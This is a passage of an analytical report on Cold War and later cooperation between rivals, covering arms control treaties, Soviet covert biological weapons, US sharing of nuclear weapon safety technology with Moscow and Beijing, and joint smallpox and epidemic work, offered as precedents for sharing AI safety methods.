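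### Steering the race towards one's own strengths

Governments may also sign limits to steer competition away from areas where a rival is winning. In *Competitive Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer draws on newly opened archives to argue that American leaders in the SALT years meant the talks to channel nuclear competition into areas where the United States was ahead.

The terms of 1972 fit this argument quite well. The Soviet Union was building silos fast while the United States had stopped, so a freeze on silos did not block anything Washington planned to build. The agreement did not limit warheads per missile, accuracy or bombers, and the United States led in all of these. The United States also traded away a missile defence programme that Congress might have cancelled, since it had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969.

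The Soviet Union also shaped the treaties to its advantage. It kept more launchers and much bigger missiles, and the ABM Treaty restricted American missile defense technology, which Moscow had reason to fear.

Cameron's essay gives an earlier example. When the Kennedy administration asked the Senate in 1963 to approve a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the treaty could increase America's lead, because the United States was better at testing underground.

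*Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, from the Washington research group NPEC, draws advice from Maurer's history. Its first rule is that the United States should not limit any technology in which it has a decisive lead. If two countries both follow this rule, they will have trouble finding anything to limit unless they disagree about who is ahead or want different things.

The archives need careful reading, though, because officials who had to win over hawkish senators had good reason to describe a treaty as a way to beat the Russians. Cameron argues instead that the same weapons programmes let Washington modernize its arsenal while limiting its size, which reassured allies such as West Germany that might otherwise have wanted their own nuclear weapons. Washington probably had both motives.

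Arms limits can also steer competition in a harmful direction. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a working paper on Nixon and the SALT talks, treats the American decision to go ahead with multiple warheads as a mistake. Its summary, on the Wilson Center's page *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, describes SALT I as an imperfect agreement that led to a large build-up. Within a few years, the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own missiles, which were bigger than the American ones and could carry more. By the late 1970s, American planners were worried about the safety of their own silos.

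### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because the same microbe can be used in a vaccine or a bomb. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

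The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections mattered less to Washington because Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. He did so partly because officials thought germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and they would also have been difficult, since a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes anthrax.

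Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian drug and vaccine business, which secretly developed biological weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. Its deputy head, Kanatzhan Alibekov, who later wrote the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) as Ken Alibek, estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff at about forty sites, and that the whole Soviet programme had some 60,000. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was meant to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came. These figures come from a defector who had a book to sell, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas confirmed the outline of his account in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), while doubting some of the details.

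An accident and disclosures by insiders exposed the programme. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later a team of American and Russian researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

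In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole organisation. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev and demanded visits. They did this privately, perhaps because a public scandal would have endangered the nuclear talks then under way. A joint team toured four sites in January 1991. The Soviet hosts had cleaned up the sites and were evasive, but the visitors saw enough to believe Pasechnik.

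Alibekov joined a return visit by Soviet officials to the United States that December. Like his colleagues, he had believed that the Americans were also running a secret programme, but he saw no sign of one. He defected the next year. Without checks, Soviet scientists had been able to justify breaking the treaty by assuming that the other side was doing the same.

In 1992 the three governments agreed on further visits, but these petered out within a few years. Russia wanted to see American drug companies' plants in return, which the companies disliked, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defensive secrets.

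Inspections might well have uncovered Biopreparat sooner, but they would have had to be intrusive. UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. The inspectors were working under a ceasefire that Iraq had accepted after losing a war, and a superpower would not have agreed to such access.

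### Verification or advantage

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is the best evidence that limits need verification. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could check, on an enormous scale, while its cheating on the nuclear treaties, which Washington could check, was small by comparison. The Krasnoyarsk radar suggests why, since Moscow tried to build it in violation of the ABM Treaty and had to tear it down.

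The ban on biological weapons is nevertheless the only agreement in the table still in force. A government has no need to withdraw if it can cheat in secret or doesn't want the weapons, so the convention's long life is little evidence of whether countries obeyed it.

The nuclear treaties ended for reasons that had little to do with verification. The United States left the ABM Treaty because the Soviet threat had gone and smaller countries were building missiles. The Trump administration left the INF Treaty partly over Russian cheating, but it also cited China, which had never joined. In 2017 an American admiral had told the Senate that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

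New START had the strictest checks of any treaty on long-range weapons, and Russia seems to have stayed at or very near its limits to the end. The United States objected to the treaty's scope. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", as RFE/RL reported, and called Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". Similarly, Japan accepted limits in the 1920s that gave it six battleships for every ten of America's, then renounced them in 1934, when it wanted a larger fleet.

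After a treaty ends, though, it is easy to find a shift in advantage that seems to explain it, just as it is easy to find a political shock that seems to explain the end of a rivalry. When President Biden extended New START for five years in February 2021, China's arsenal was already growing and Russia had led in short-range weapons for decades. SIPRI estimates that China went from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 620 in 2026, but that the United States and Russia still hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads. A change of president explains at least as much as a change in the balance of weapons. The three treaties that Washington left or let lapse ended under Republican presidents, although Republicans had also negotiated SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START.

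Russia's suspension in 2023 doesn't fit either explanation. The balance of nuclear forces had not shifted against Moscow, and it had no complaint about verification serious enough to explain the decision. According to UCS's *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Russia was using the treaty as leverage over Ukraine. Ryabkov has said that Russia will not discuss arms control separately from other issues. FAS expects this refusal to last and thinks China takes a similar view, since Beijing suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

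Verification mostly determines which limits rivals can agree on and whether they keep them. How long a treaty lasts depends more on whether both governments still want it. When both do, limits on things that satellites can count have survived for years without inspectors or a treaty in force, as they did from 1977 to 1986. But nobody could have relied on satellites to enforce the ban on biological weapons, even if both governments had strongly wanted it.

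Treaties with no end date also seem to last longer. The ABM and INF treaties had none, and each lasted about thirty years. START and New START each lasted fifteen, and New START would have expired after ten if Biden had not extended it two days before it ran out. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but the likely reason is that a president who wants to leave an open-ended treaty has to announce it and take the blame. Trump only had to leave Putin's offer unanswered for New START to end.

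## Sharing nuclear weapon safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China

Arms treaties deal with weapons that a rival might use on purpose, but a nuclear warhead can also explode by accident or be set off by a thief or a rogue officer. After such an explosion at a Soviet base during a crisis in the 1960s, Moscow might have assumed an American attack and fired back. The United States therefore had a selfish reason to help its enemy keep warheads safe. It gave such help in the early 1960s and again in the 1990s, but it refused China and Pakistan. These decisions are the nearest precedent for rivals sharing AI safety methods.

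### Coded locks and sensors

A *permissive action link* is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy wanted them because the United States had stationed warheads in Europe for its allies' forces to use in a war. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one. Kennedy halted further shipments until there were plans to fit the locks.

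The early locks were electromechanical switches, some with a single four-digit code. Someone entering a new code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later locks disable the weapon after a few wrong tries, and they sit so deep inside it that a thief trying to bypass them would probably wreck the weapon.

An *environmental sensing device* is a safety switch that should close only under the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or the air pressure at a certain height. Its weakness, the engineer Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, is that a bomb falling out of a crashing aircraft can go through much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose.

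In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell to the ground. One had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. On other flights, short circuits or human error had left switches of the same kind in the armed position.

In the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested components in fires and other accident conditions. Circuit boards melted and made connections that nobody had predicted. In response, the engineers developed a new approach to the safety of the whole warhead. Barriers now shield the detonators from stray electricity, and arming signals can pass only through a "strong link", a switch that stays in the safe position if an accident damages it. Only a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce can operate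 the switch. Since 1968, the American standard has been that an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion.

A government could add a 1962-type lock to an existing weapon. The later methods affect the design of the entire warhead, so they are hard to explain without explaining much of the warhead too.

Armed forces often dislike safety devices because each one adds a part that could fail when the weapon is needed. The US Army resisted sensors on its missile warheads in the late 1950s, and Sandia's engineers sometimes waited decades for approval of changes they considered urgent. Any army would be even more wary of a safety device that came from its enemy.

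Helping a rival secure its weapons also carries a risk for the helper, because a government that trusts the locks on its weapons may station them in more places or keep more of them ready to fire. Under Kennedy, plans to install locks allowed the United States to ship more weapons to Europe.

### Ding's argument

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some nuclear states and not others. Other scholars point to the risk of spreading nuclear weapons and the political drawbacks of helping an adversary. Ding argues in five steps that the technology itself matters more.

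1. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion in one country endangers others, so a country with better safety methods has a reason to share them, even with an enemy.
2. Some methods are simple enough for an engineer to copy from a description. Complex ones are part of the weapon's design.
3. Complex methods depend on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Documents are therefore not enough, and engineers from the two countries have to work together.
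4. This work brings both sides close to secrets. The helpers must teach without revealing their own designs, and the other side must reveal something about its weapons to get useful advice.
5. Engineers can manage this only if they trust each other, and that trust comes from earlier technical cooperation.

If this is right, bitter enemies can share simple methods without any contact between their laboratories, but they can share complex ones only after the laboratories have built a strong relationship.

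The United States' own experience supports the third step well. In the 2000s the country struggled for years to make a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept poor records and most of the staff who had made the material in the 1980s had left. If American engineers couldn't recover the method from their own files, foreign engineers would be unlikely to do better. The fifth step is more doubtful, because governments decide what to share with a nuclear rival, and they may refuse even when the engineers get on well.

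### Four cases

**The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963.** Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to put coded locks on its warheads, as the United States was doing. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the American locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet engineers didn't need American blueprints, because it was useful just to know that a weapon could have a coded lock and that the Americans thought it worth the trouble. Soviet forces later used locks of their own, though it is unclear how much the American hint contributed. A country can't suspend this kind of help in a later crisis, because its rival already knows the idea.

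In the 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists were interested in American locks and in ways to make warheads safer. The Clinton administration refused to explain the locks, reportedly because it feared that doing so would reveal too much about American warheads.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and became an American partner after the attacks of September 2001. Washington worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani warhead, so it paid for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles to help guard the arsenal. It withheld its warhead locks, however, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapon.

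**Russia, 1994 to 2007**

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. In December 1994 their governments signed an agreement to exchange information about warhead safety and security, and the laboratories then worked together on problems such as how explosives behave in accidents. Ding classes this as sharing complex methods.

The table compares the cases with the three explanations. The ratings are rough.

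| Case | Complexity and outcome | Ties between laboratories | Political cost | Risk of spreading weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Simple, shared | Almost none | High | Low |
| China | Complex, withheld | Some, but narrow | High | Medium |
| Pakistan | Complex, withheld | Almost none | High, then lower | High |
| Russia | Complex, shared | Strong | Low at first | Low |

Fear of political damage does not explain the Soviet case well, because the end of 1962 was one of the worst times to help Moscow. It also doesn't explain why Pakistan did not get the locks after it became a partner. The risk of spreading nuclear weapons explains both cases better. The Soviet Union and Russia already had huge arsenals, while Pakistan was a new nuclear state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and helping it might have encouraged other countries to build weapons.

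China is the most useful remaining test because it had owned nuclear weapons since 1964, so help with safety wouldn't have created a new nuclear state, but Washington still refused. Ding attributes the refusal to the two countries' engineers not having worked together enough. Another possible explanation is relative gains, the concern that a rival will benefit more. Hecker, who ran the American side of many of these contacts, notes that the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted only about 45. American and Russian scientists could work as equals, but China would clearly have had more to learn.

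### How the American and Chinese laboratories came into contact

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's history by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997.

Chinese scientists visited Los Alamos in July 1978, mainly to discuss basic physics and fusion. One of them, Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked alongside a Los Alamos scientist in Copenhagen in the 1960s. The Americans learned much later how close Yang was to the Chinese weapons programme. At a Washington dinner in January 1979, Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, told Wang Ganchang, a physicist who had led China's experimental work on the bomb, that his interest was "defense science".

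Yang arranged for Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. Agnew walked through the tunnels and brought back pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse, along with a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The US Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help.

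The treaty was a weak reason for the refusal. It bars its members from helping *non-nuclear* states to make weapons, and it counts any country that tested before 1967 as a nuclear state. China had tested in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal short-sighted. Political risk can't easily explain the decision either, because in 1982 China was a partner against the Soviet Union. Ding's explanation fits better, because contacts between the weapons laboratories had barely begun. A worry about Pakistan, which China was then helping with nuclear technology, also fits better.

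The contacts grew through the 1980s, when Chinese researchers worked at a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos and trained in accounting for nuclear material. In 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the "father" of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Two years later five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. Three of them worked in intelligence analysis, and according to Hecker their hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. Each side was plainly using the visits to study the other.

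In 1994 Hecker made two trips to China. After the first, Los Alamos told the Energy Department that Chinese warheads seemed to depend on careful handling for their safety. Their designers apparently had not ruled out a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally detonated at one point, and had not yet adopted explosives that resist shock and fire. Russia may already have helped China with locks on its weapons.

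On the second trip, in October, Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. His hosts proposed joint research in eight areas and showed particular interest in making warheads inherently safer. Hecker later learned that China had conducted a nuclear test that week, part of the series that produced its smaller modern warheads.

Hecker recommended including warhead safety in a joint programme. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes. Hecker blames these restrictions for the loss of Los Alamos's close ties with Chinese weapons scientists.

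This is a problem for Ding's theory. Chinese and American engineers seem to have trusted each other well enough in October 1994 to discuss warhead safety, and their relationship might have deepened as the Russian one did if Washington had not stopped it. Weak technical ties may therefore have been partly a result of political risk and espionage fears, rather than a separate cause of the refusal.

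### The Cox Report

The programme that Washington did approve was small. Each country paid its own costs, and counterintelligence officers watched over the American side. The programme included workshops on export controls and on verifying a nuclear test ban. The main event was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed officials how locks, sensors and accounting methods could protect a store of nuclear material.

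That month the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a summary of a critique by CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre. Its interest in the laboratories began with an informant who had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had details of the W88, the most modern American submarine warhead.

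The committee finished a secret report in January 1999 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), released a public version on 25 May. That version said that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and that visits by Chinese weapons scientists had helped Beijing identify Americans to approach.

The scandal had already broken in March, when the New York Times reported a theft of secrets from Los Alamos and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling secret files but never with spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker doesn't think Lee was innocent and calls his security violations "egregious".

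The Chinese side started postponing visits and joint work in February 1999. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May would probably have interrupted the programme anyway, because Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington in protest. Unlike other contacts, those between the weapons laboratories did not recover from the bombing.

Beijing made it hard to restart the cooperation. When Hecker proposed doing so in 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the Mianyang laboratory, said the Americans would first have to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would agree only that it had been legal, and the general in charge of the Chinese programme wouldn't give way. According to Hu, many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and the scientists who had built China's bomb felt humiliated when even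 relatives thought they had copied it.

Scientists as well as politicians in both countries were thus penalized for cooperating. Colaresi found that leaders lose office when a rival doesn't reward their offers, but that finding doesn't cover this case, because the exchange was working as planned when the accusations began.

### Leaked secrets or a safer China

American intelligence agencies published the best evidence on leaks in April 1999, and it supports part of the accusation. They concluded that China had obtained secret warhead information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that this "probably accelerated" its weapons programme (Arms Control Association, *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*). They thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to have copied American ones.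 They listed contact with foreign scientists among China's sources, alongside spying, published research and its own work, but couldn't say how much each had contributed.

The most serious charge against the exchange programme, that it was the source of the W88 information, can't be true, because the informant appeared in 1995, before the first joint workshops in 1996. The looser contacts of the 1980s and early 1990s could have been the source, but nobody has shown that they were.

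A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) quotes the panel's warning that the value of these contacts "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets". The physicist Panofsky similarly complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the Cox Report listed losses without weighing them against U.S. gains. Those gains included a close look at Chinese weapons sites that the United States had never seen from the inside.

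Hecker goes further and argues that cooperation helped make China a more responsible nuclear state. In the early 1990s, China had weak export controls and was giving nuclear help to Pakistan and Iran. Today it has modern nuclear regulators and much better protection for its nuclear material, and Americans trained some of the specialists who built those systems.

He is probably right about the civilian side, where the link between training and results is fairly direct. His case is weaker for the weapons complex, because he writes both that nobody knows how much of the improvement reached it and that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. China also had other reasons to tighten its export controls, such as American sanctions and the wish to buy American reactors.

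Hecker's account contains a better argument for the critics than the Cox Report did. He thinks China wanted to know "how" American laboratories worked more than "what" was in their warheads. China later rebuilt its weapons complex along American lines, with large research facilities, computer simulation and a dedicated graduate school. Visits between scientists therefore did help China modernise its nuclear forces, even if every visitor obeyed the rules and no secrets were stolen. But China also learned from American universities and published research, which Washington would have struggled to close to it.

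Ending the exchanges didn't isolate the Chinese laboratories either. Russian laboratories had begun working with them in the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons, and were still doing so in 2020. The United States lost its insight into the Chinese programme and any chance to discuss warhead safety with the laboratories, while Russia kept both. Hecker sees a similarity between the Cox Report and *Containment Breach*, a recent House report that accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research.

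### The centre near Beijing

Cooperation on protecting nuclear material continued through China's civilian agencies. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese teams improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material that terrorists might have used in a dirty bomb. In January 2011 Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build a joint training centre, which opened in a suburb of Beijing in March 2016. Its staff teach guards and engineers from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smuggling.

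This work had several advantages over the weapons exchanges. Both governments feared nuclear terrorism, and guards could be trained to spot intruders without either country showing the other a warhead or revealing anything about bomb design. China also owned and ran the finished centre, so training there could continue if American officials stopped coming.

Weapons scientists also cooperated through a university. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the Beijing institute that does the theoretical work on China's warheads. They had taken little part in official cooperation since 1999, but they could meet a retired director of Los Alamos at Stanford's centre in Beijing. Participants studied how terrorists might attack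 and how to trace the origin of nuclear material. China restricted its scientists' foreign travel after 2013, so most of the meetings took place in China, until the pandemic interrupted them.

Official cooperation at the training centre has since stopped. NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, says that competition between the two countries has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations, one of which runs the centre, held talks there among experts from both countries. The expert group has met several times since 2018.

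Artificial intelligence was one of the main subjects. Participants discussed using it to detect intruders and track nuclear material, as well as the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear sites. According to Thorpe (2026), a fellow at NTI, they agreed that humans should stay involved in every decision that AI systems help make inside nuclear facilities. Both delegations also said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities in wartime.

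NTI organised the talks and has an interest in presenting them favourably. These agreements commit neither government to anything. In 2020 Brad Roberts, a nuclear policy specialist at an American weapons laboratory, reviewed earlier expert talks on nuclear weapons between the two countries. According to Hecker's summary, the review found that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other but had no lasting effect on policy.

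The July group wants to influence governments' 2027 review of the only binding treaty on protecting nuclear material. At that review, American and Chinese officials could work together on nuclear security in a meeting of many countries, which is easier for either government to attend than a meeting with its rival alone.

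## Joint work against disease: smallpox with the Soviet Union, and epidemics with China

The most successful joint project of the Cold War was the eradication of smallpox through the World Health Organization (WHO), which neither superpower controlled. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied most of the money and vaccine. American and Chinese health officials also worked together for decades, but their cooperation broke down when a new epidemic arrived.

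### The Soviet proposal of 1958

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, a history of the eradication campaign, cites an estimate that the disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all the century's wars. By the 1950s vaccination had almost eliminated smallpox from Europe and North America, but it was still common in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil.

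In May 1958 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, met in Minneapolis. The Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO ten years earlier and was sending a delegation for the first time. Its leader, the deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox everywhere. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Because of air travel, even countries far from any outbreak had to keep vaccinating. Zhdanov argued that one worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever, and he offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that kept well in hot climates.

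The American delegation showed little interest. The United States was the WHO's largest donor and was already paying for a malaria campaign that did not involve the Soviets. The assembly adopted the smallpox goal in 1959 but set aside no special funds for it. For several years the programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

### Why Washington joined

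By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. American epidemiologists began to see smallpox as the better target. The virus had no animal host, and almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so health workers could find the cases.

President Johnson also had a political reason to fight smallpox. The Vietnam War was damaging the American reputation in poorer countries, and fighting the disease was a cheap way to repair it. In May 1965 he said the United States would work with others to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975". Officials defended such health programmes differently at home, with one arguing in a speech that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

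The WHO got its money for smallpox eradication partly by accident. Its director general, Marcolino Candau, feared that a second failed eradication campaign would ruin the organisation. In 1966 he asked for $2.4 million for smallpox, apparently expecting the rich countries to object and the assembly to cut the sum. The rich countries did object, and the United States and France proposed a lower ceiling for the WHO's budget. Developing countries outvoted them, by the narrowest margin on any WHO budget until then.

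### Who gave what

The intensified programme began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. It cost $98 million in all. About a third came from the budgets of the WHO and other international bodies, to which the United States was the leading donor, and Washington paid another $25 million directly.

The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine, most of them directly to the countries that needed them. The United States gave about 190 million. No other country could have made vaccine on the Soviet scale, so each superpower supplied something the other would have found hard to replace.

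Donald Henderson, an epidemiologist from what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran the smallpox programme from Geneva while the US government paid his salary. The Soviets had wanted a Russian in the job. In 1967 Henderson nervously asked the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, whether the Soviet Union would keep supplying vaccine. Venediktov replied that Moscow had "checked you out" and would support him. He could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but he added that once a Soviet production quota was set, it was likely to be met every year.

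Health officials from many countries, including the Soviet Union, worked for the programme on loan from their governments, and more than 150,000 local workers did most of the vaccinating. Zhdanov had proposed compulsory vaccination of everyone in the affected countries. When this proved impractical, the staff searched for new outbreaks and vaccinated the people living around each one, so that the virus had nobody nearby to infect. A laboratory in Moscow and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta divided the advanced analysis of samples between them.

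Soviet diplomats could also reach places where Americans were unwelcome. Somalia was hiding cases, and Henderson told VOA (2009) that his staff got their reports from the Russian embassy there. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally, in October 1977. According to the CDC, an American and a Czechoslovak led the WHO team that confirmed his case as the last. The World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox on 8 May 1980. American naval officers were due in Moscow four days later for the two countries' yearly review of incidents at sea.

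### What the WHO spared the two governments

Neither superpower would have let the other take the credit for ending smallpox, and Manela describes the WHO as a neutral "receptacle" for that credit. The Soviet Union could say that it had proposed the campaign, as Henderson took care to acknowledge in public. The United States could point to the money it gave and to Henderson, the American in charge. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the campaign let both countries show off their strengths while ending imported cases at home.

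The WHO also let officials deal with awkward matters in private. Some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, and a public complaint would have humiliated the donor. Henderson told colleagues that such problems should "not be openly discussed" and worked with Venediktov on quality controls instead.

Leaders in Washington and Moscow approved the programme and then largely ignored it. Manela thinks their inattention was one of its main protections, because it left the work to mid-level health officials who agreed on what good medical practice was. Henderson remembered only one Cold War quarrel, when the Soviet co-author of the final report insisted on leaving out a quotation from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela says the archives show a more fragile relationship than Henderson remembered.

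Smallpox eradication was an easier test of cooperation than its Cold War dates suggest. It began during the Vietnam War, but most of the work took place in the calmer 1970s, and the last natural case came two years before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. It also required very little of the United States and the Soviet Union at home. The outbreaks were in other countries, so neither had to admit the other's doctors to its own hospitals, and the Soviet military could keep secretly making weapons from the virus while Soviet doctors helped eradicate it.

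### American disease experts in Beijing

The United States and China worked together on outbreaks in China. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002, and officials played it down for months. In April 2003 a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that hospitals in Beijing were hiding cases. The government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and began to report cases openly. The disease killed nearly 800 people worldwide, but none in the United States.

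The CDC opened an office in China that year. Its staff helped build a national system for tracking influenza, trained laboratories to diagnose tuberculosis, and supported the response when a bird flu called H7N9 infected people in 2013. China shared the virus's genetic sequences within weeks. An older joint study has helped prevent millions of birth defects, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

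The United States and China also cooperated against Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, then both backed a new disease-control agency for the African Union. As with smallpox, the rivals were fighting a disease outside their own territory.

The US CDC's Beijing office shrank before COVID-19. It had 47 staff, eight of them American, when President Trump took office in January 2017, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. By the end of 2019 it had about 14, three of them American. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, found that the programme meant to spot new infectious diseases had gone from four Americans to none. One American epidemiologist had worked inside China's disease-control agency. She left in July 2019 and the US CDC abolished her post, citing China's "excellent technical capability".

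Part of the reason was money. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million for outbreak work around the world, and that money ran out in 2019. The National Science Foundation closed its Beijing office in 2018, along with all its other foreign offices. But a US official told Reuters that the White House had been pressing agencies to stop funding programmes in China because it saw the relationship as one-sided. When the American ambassador defended the programmes, an administration official told him to "get with the program".

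China had also been pulling back from cooperation. It reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus research that the United States was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

### The breakdown over COVID-19

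On 30 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan warned colleagues about patients with a new respiratory disease, and local officials accused him of spreading rumours. The United States offered to send CDC experts in early January, but China kept them out for weeks. Two Americans entered as members of a WHO mission that toured China from 16 to 24 February.

On 25 February Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused China of mishandling the epidemic through censorship, Taylor of Reuters reported a month later. Trump began calling the virus the "Chinese virus", and China expelled American journalists. In April Trump suspended payments to the WHO, which he accused of shielding Beijing, and in July he gave notice that the United States would leave.

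A better-staffed American office probably would not have changed much. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, told Greenberg that it might have sent an earlier warning, but Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that "the problem was China", because Beijing was silencing its own doctors. Americans working beside Chinese epidemiologists might have heard rumours sooner, but officials who hid cases from their own superiors would probably have hidden them from foreigners too.

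Some contact survived the pandemic. The CDC still has an office in China that helps train Chinese epidemiologists, and the head of China's disease-control agency met its acting director in May 2026 (China CDC, *Director Wang Jianwei Meets with Dr. Jeanette Rainey*, 2026).

### The science and technology agreement

The legal basis for much of this work is the agreement on science and technology that President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979. It came out of a trip to China in the summer of 1978 by Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, who proposed joint work in fields including agriculture, earthquakes and public health. Scientific exchanges tripled in 1979, according to Hecker.

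The agreement requires no particular project. It sets terms on matters such as intellectual property, and agencies of the two governments write their own accords under it. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements. The two governments had to renew the agreement about every five years. In August 2023 they began extending it six months at a time while they negotiated, and a year later they let it lapse.

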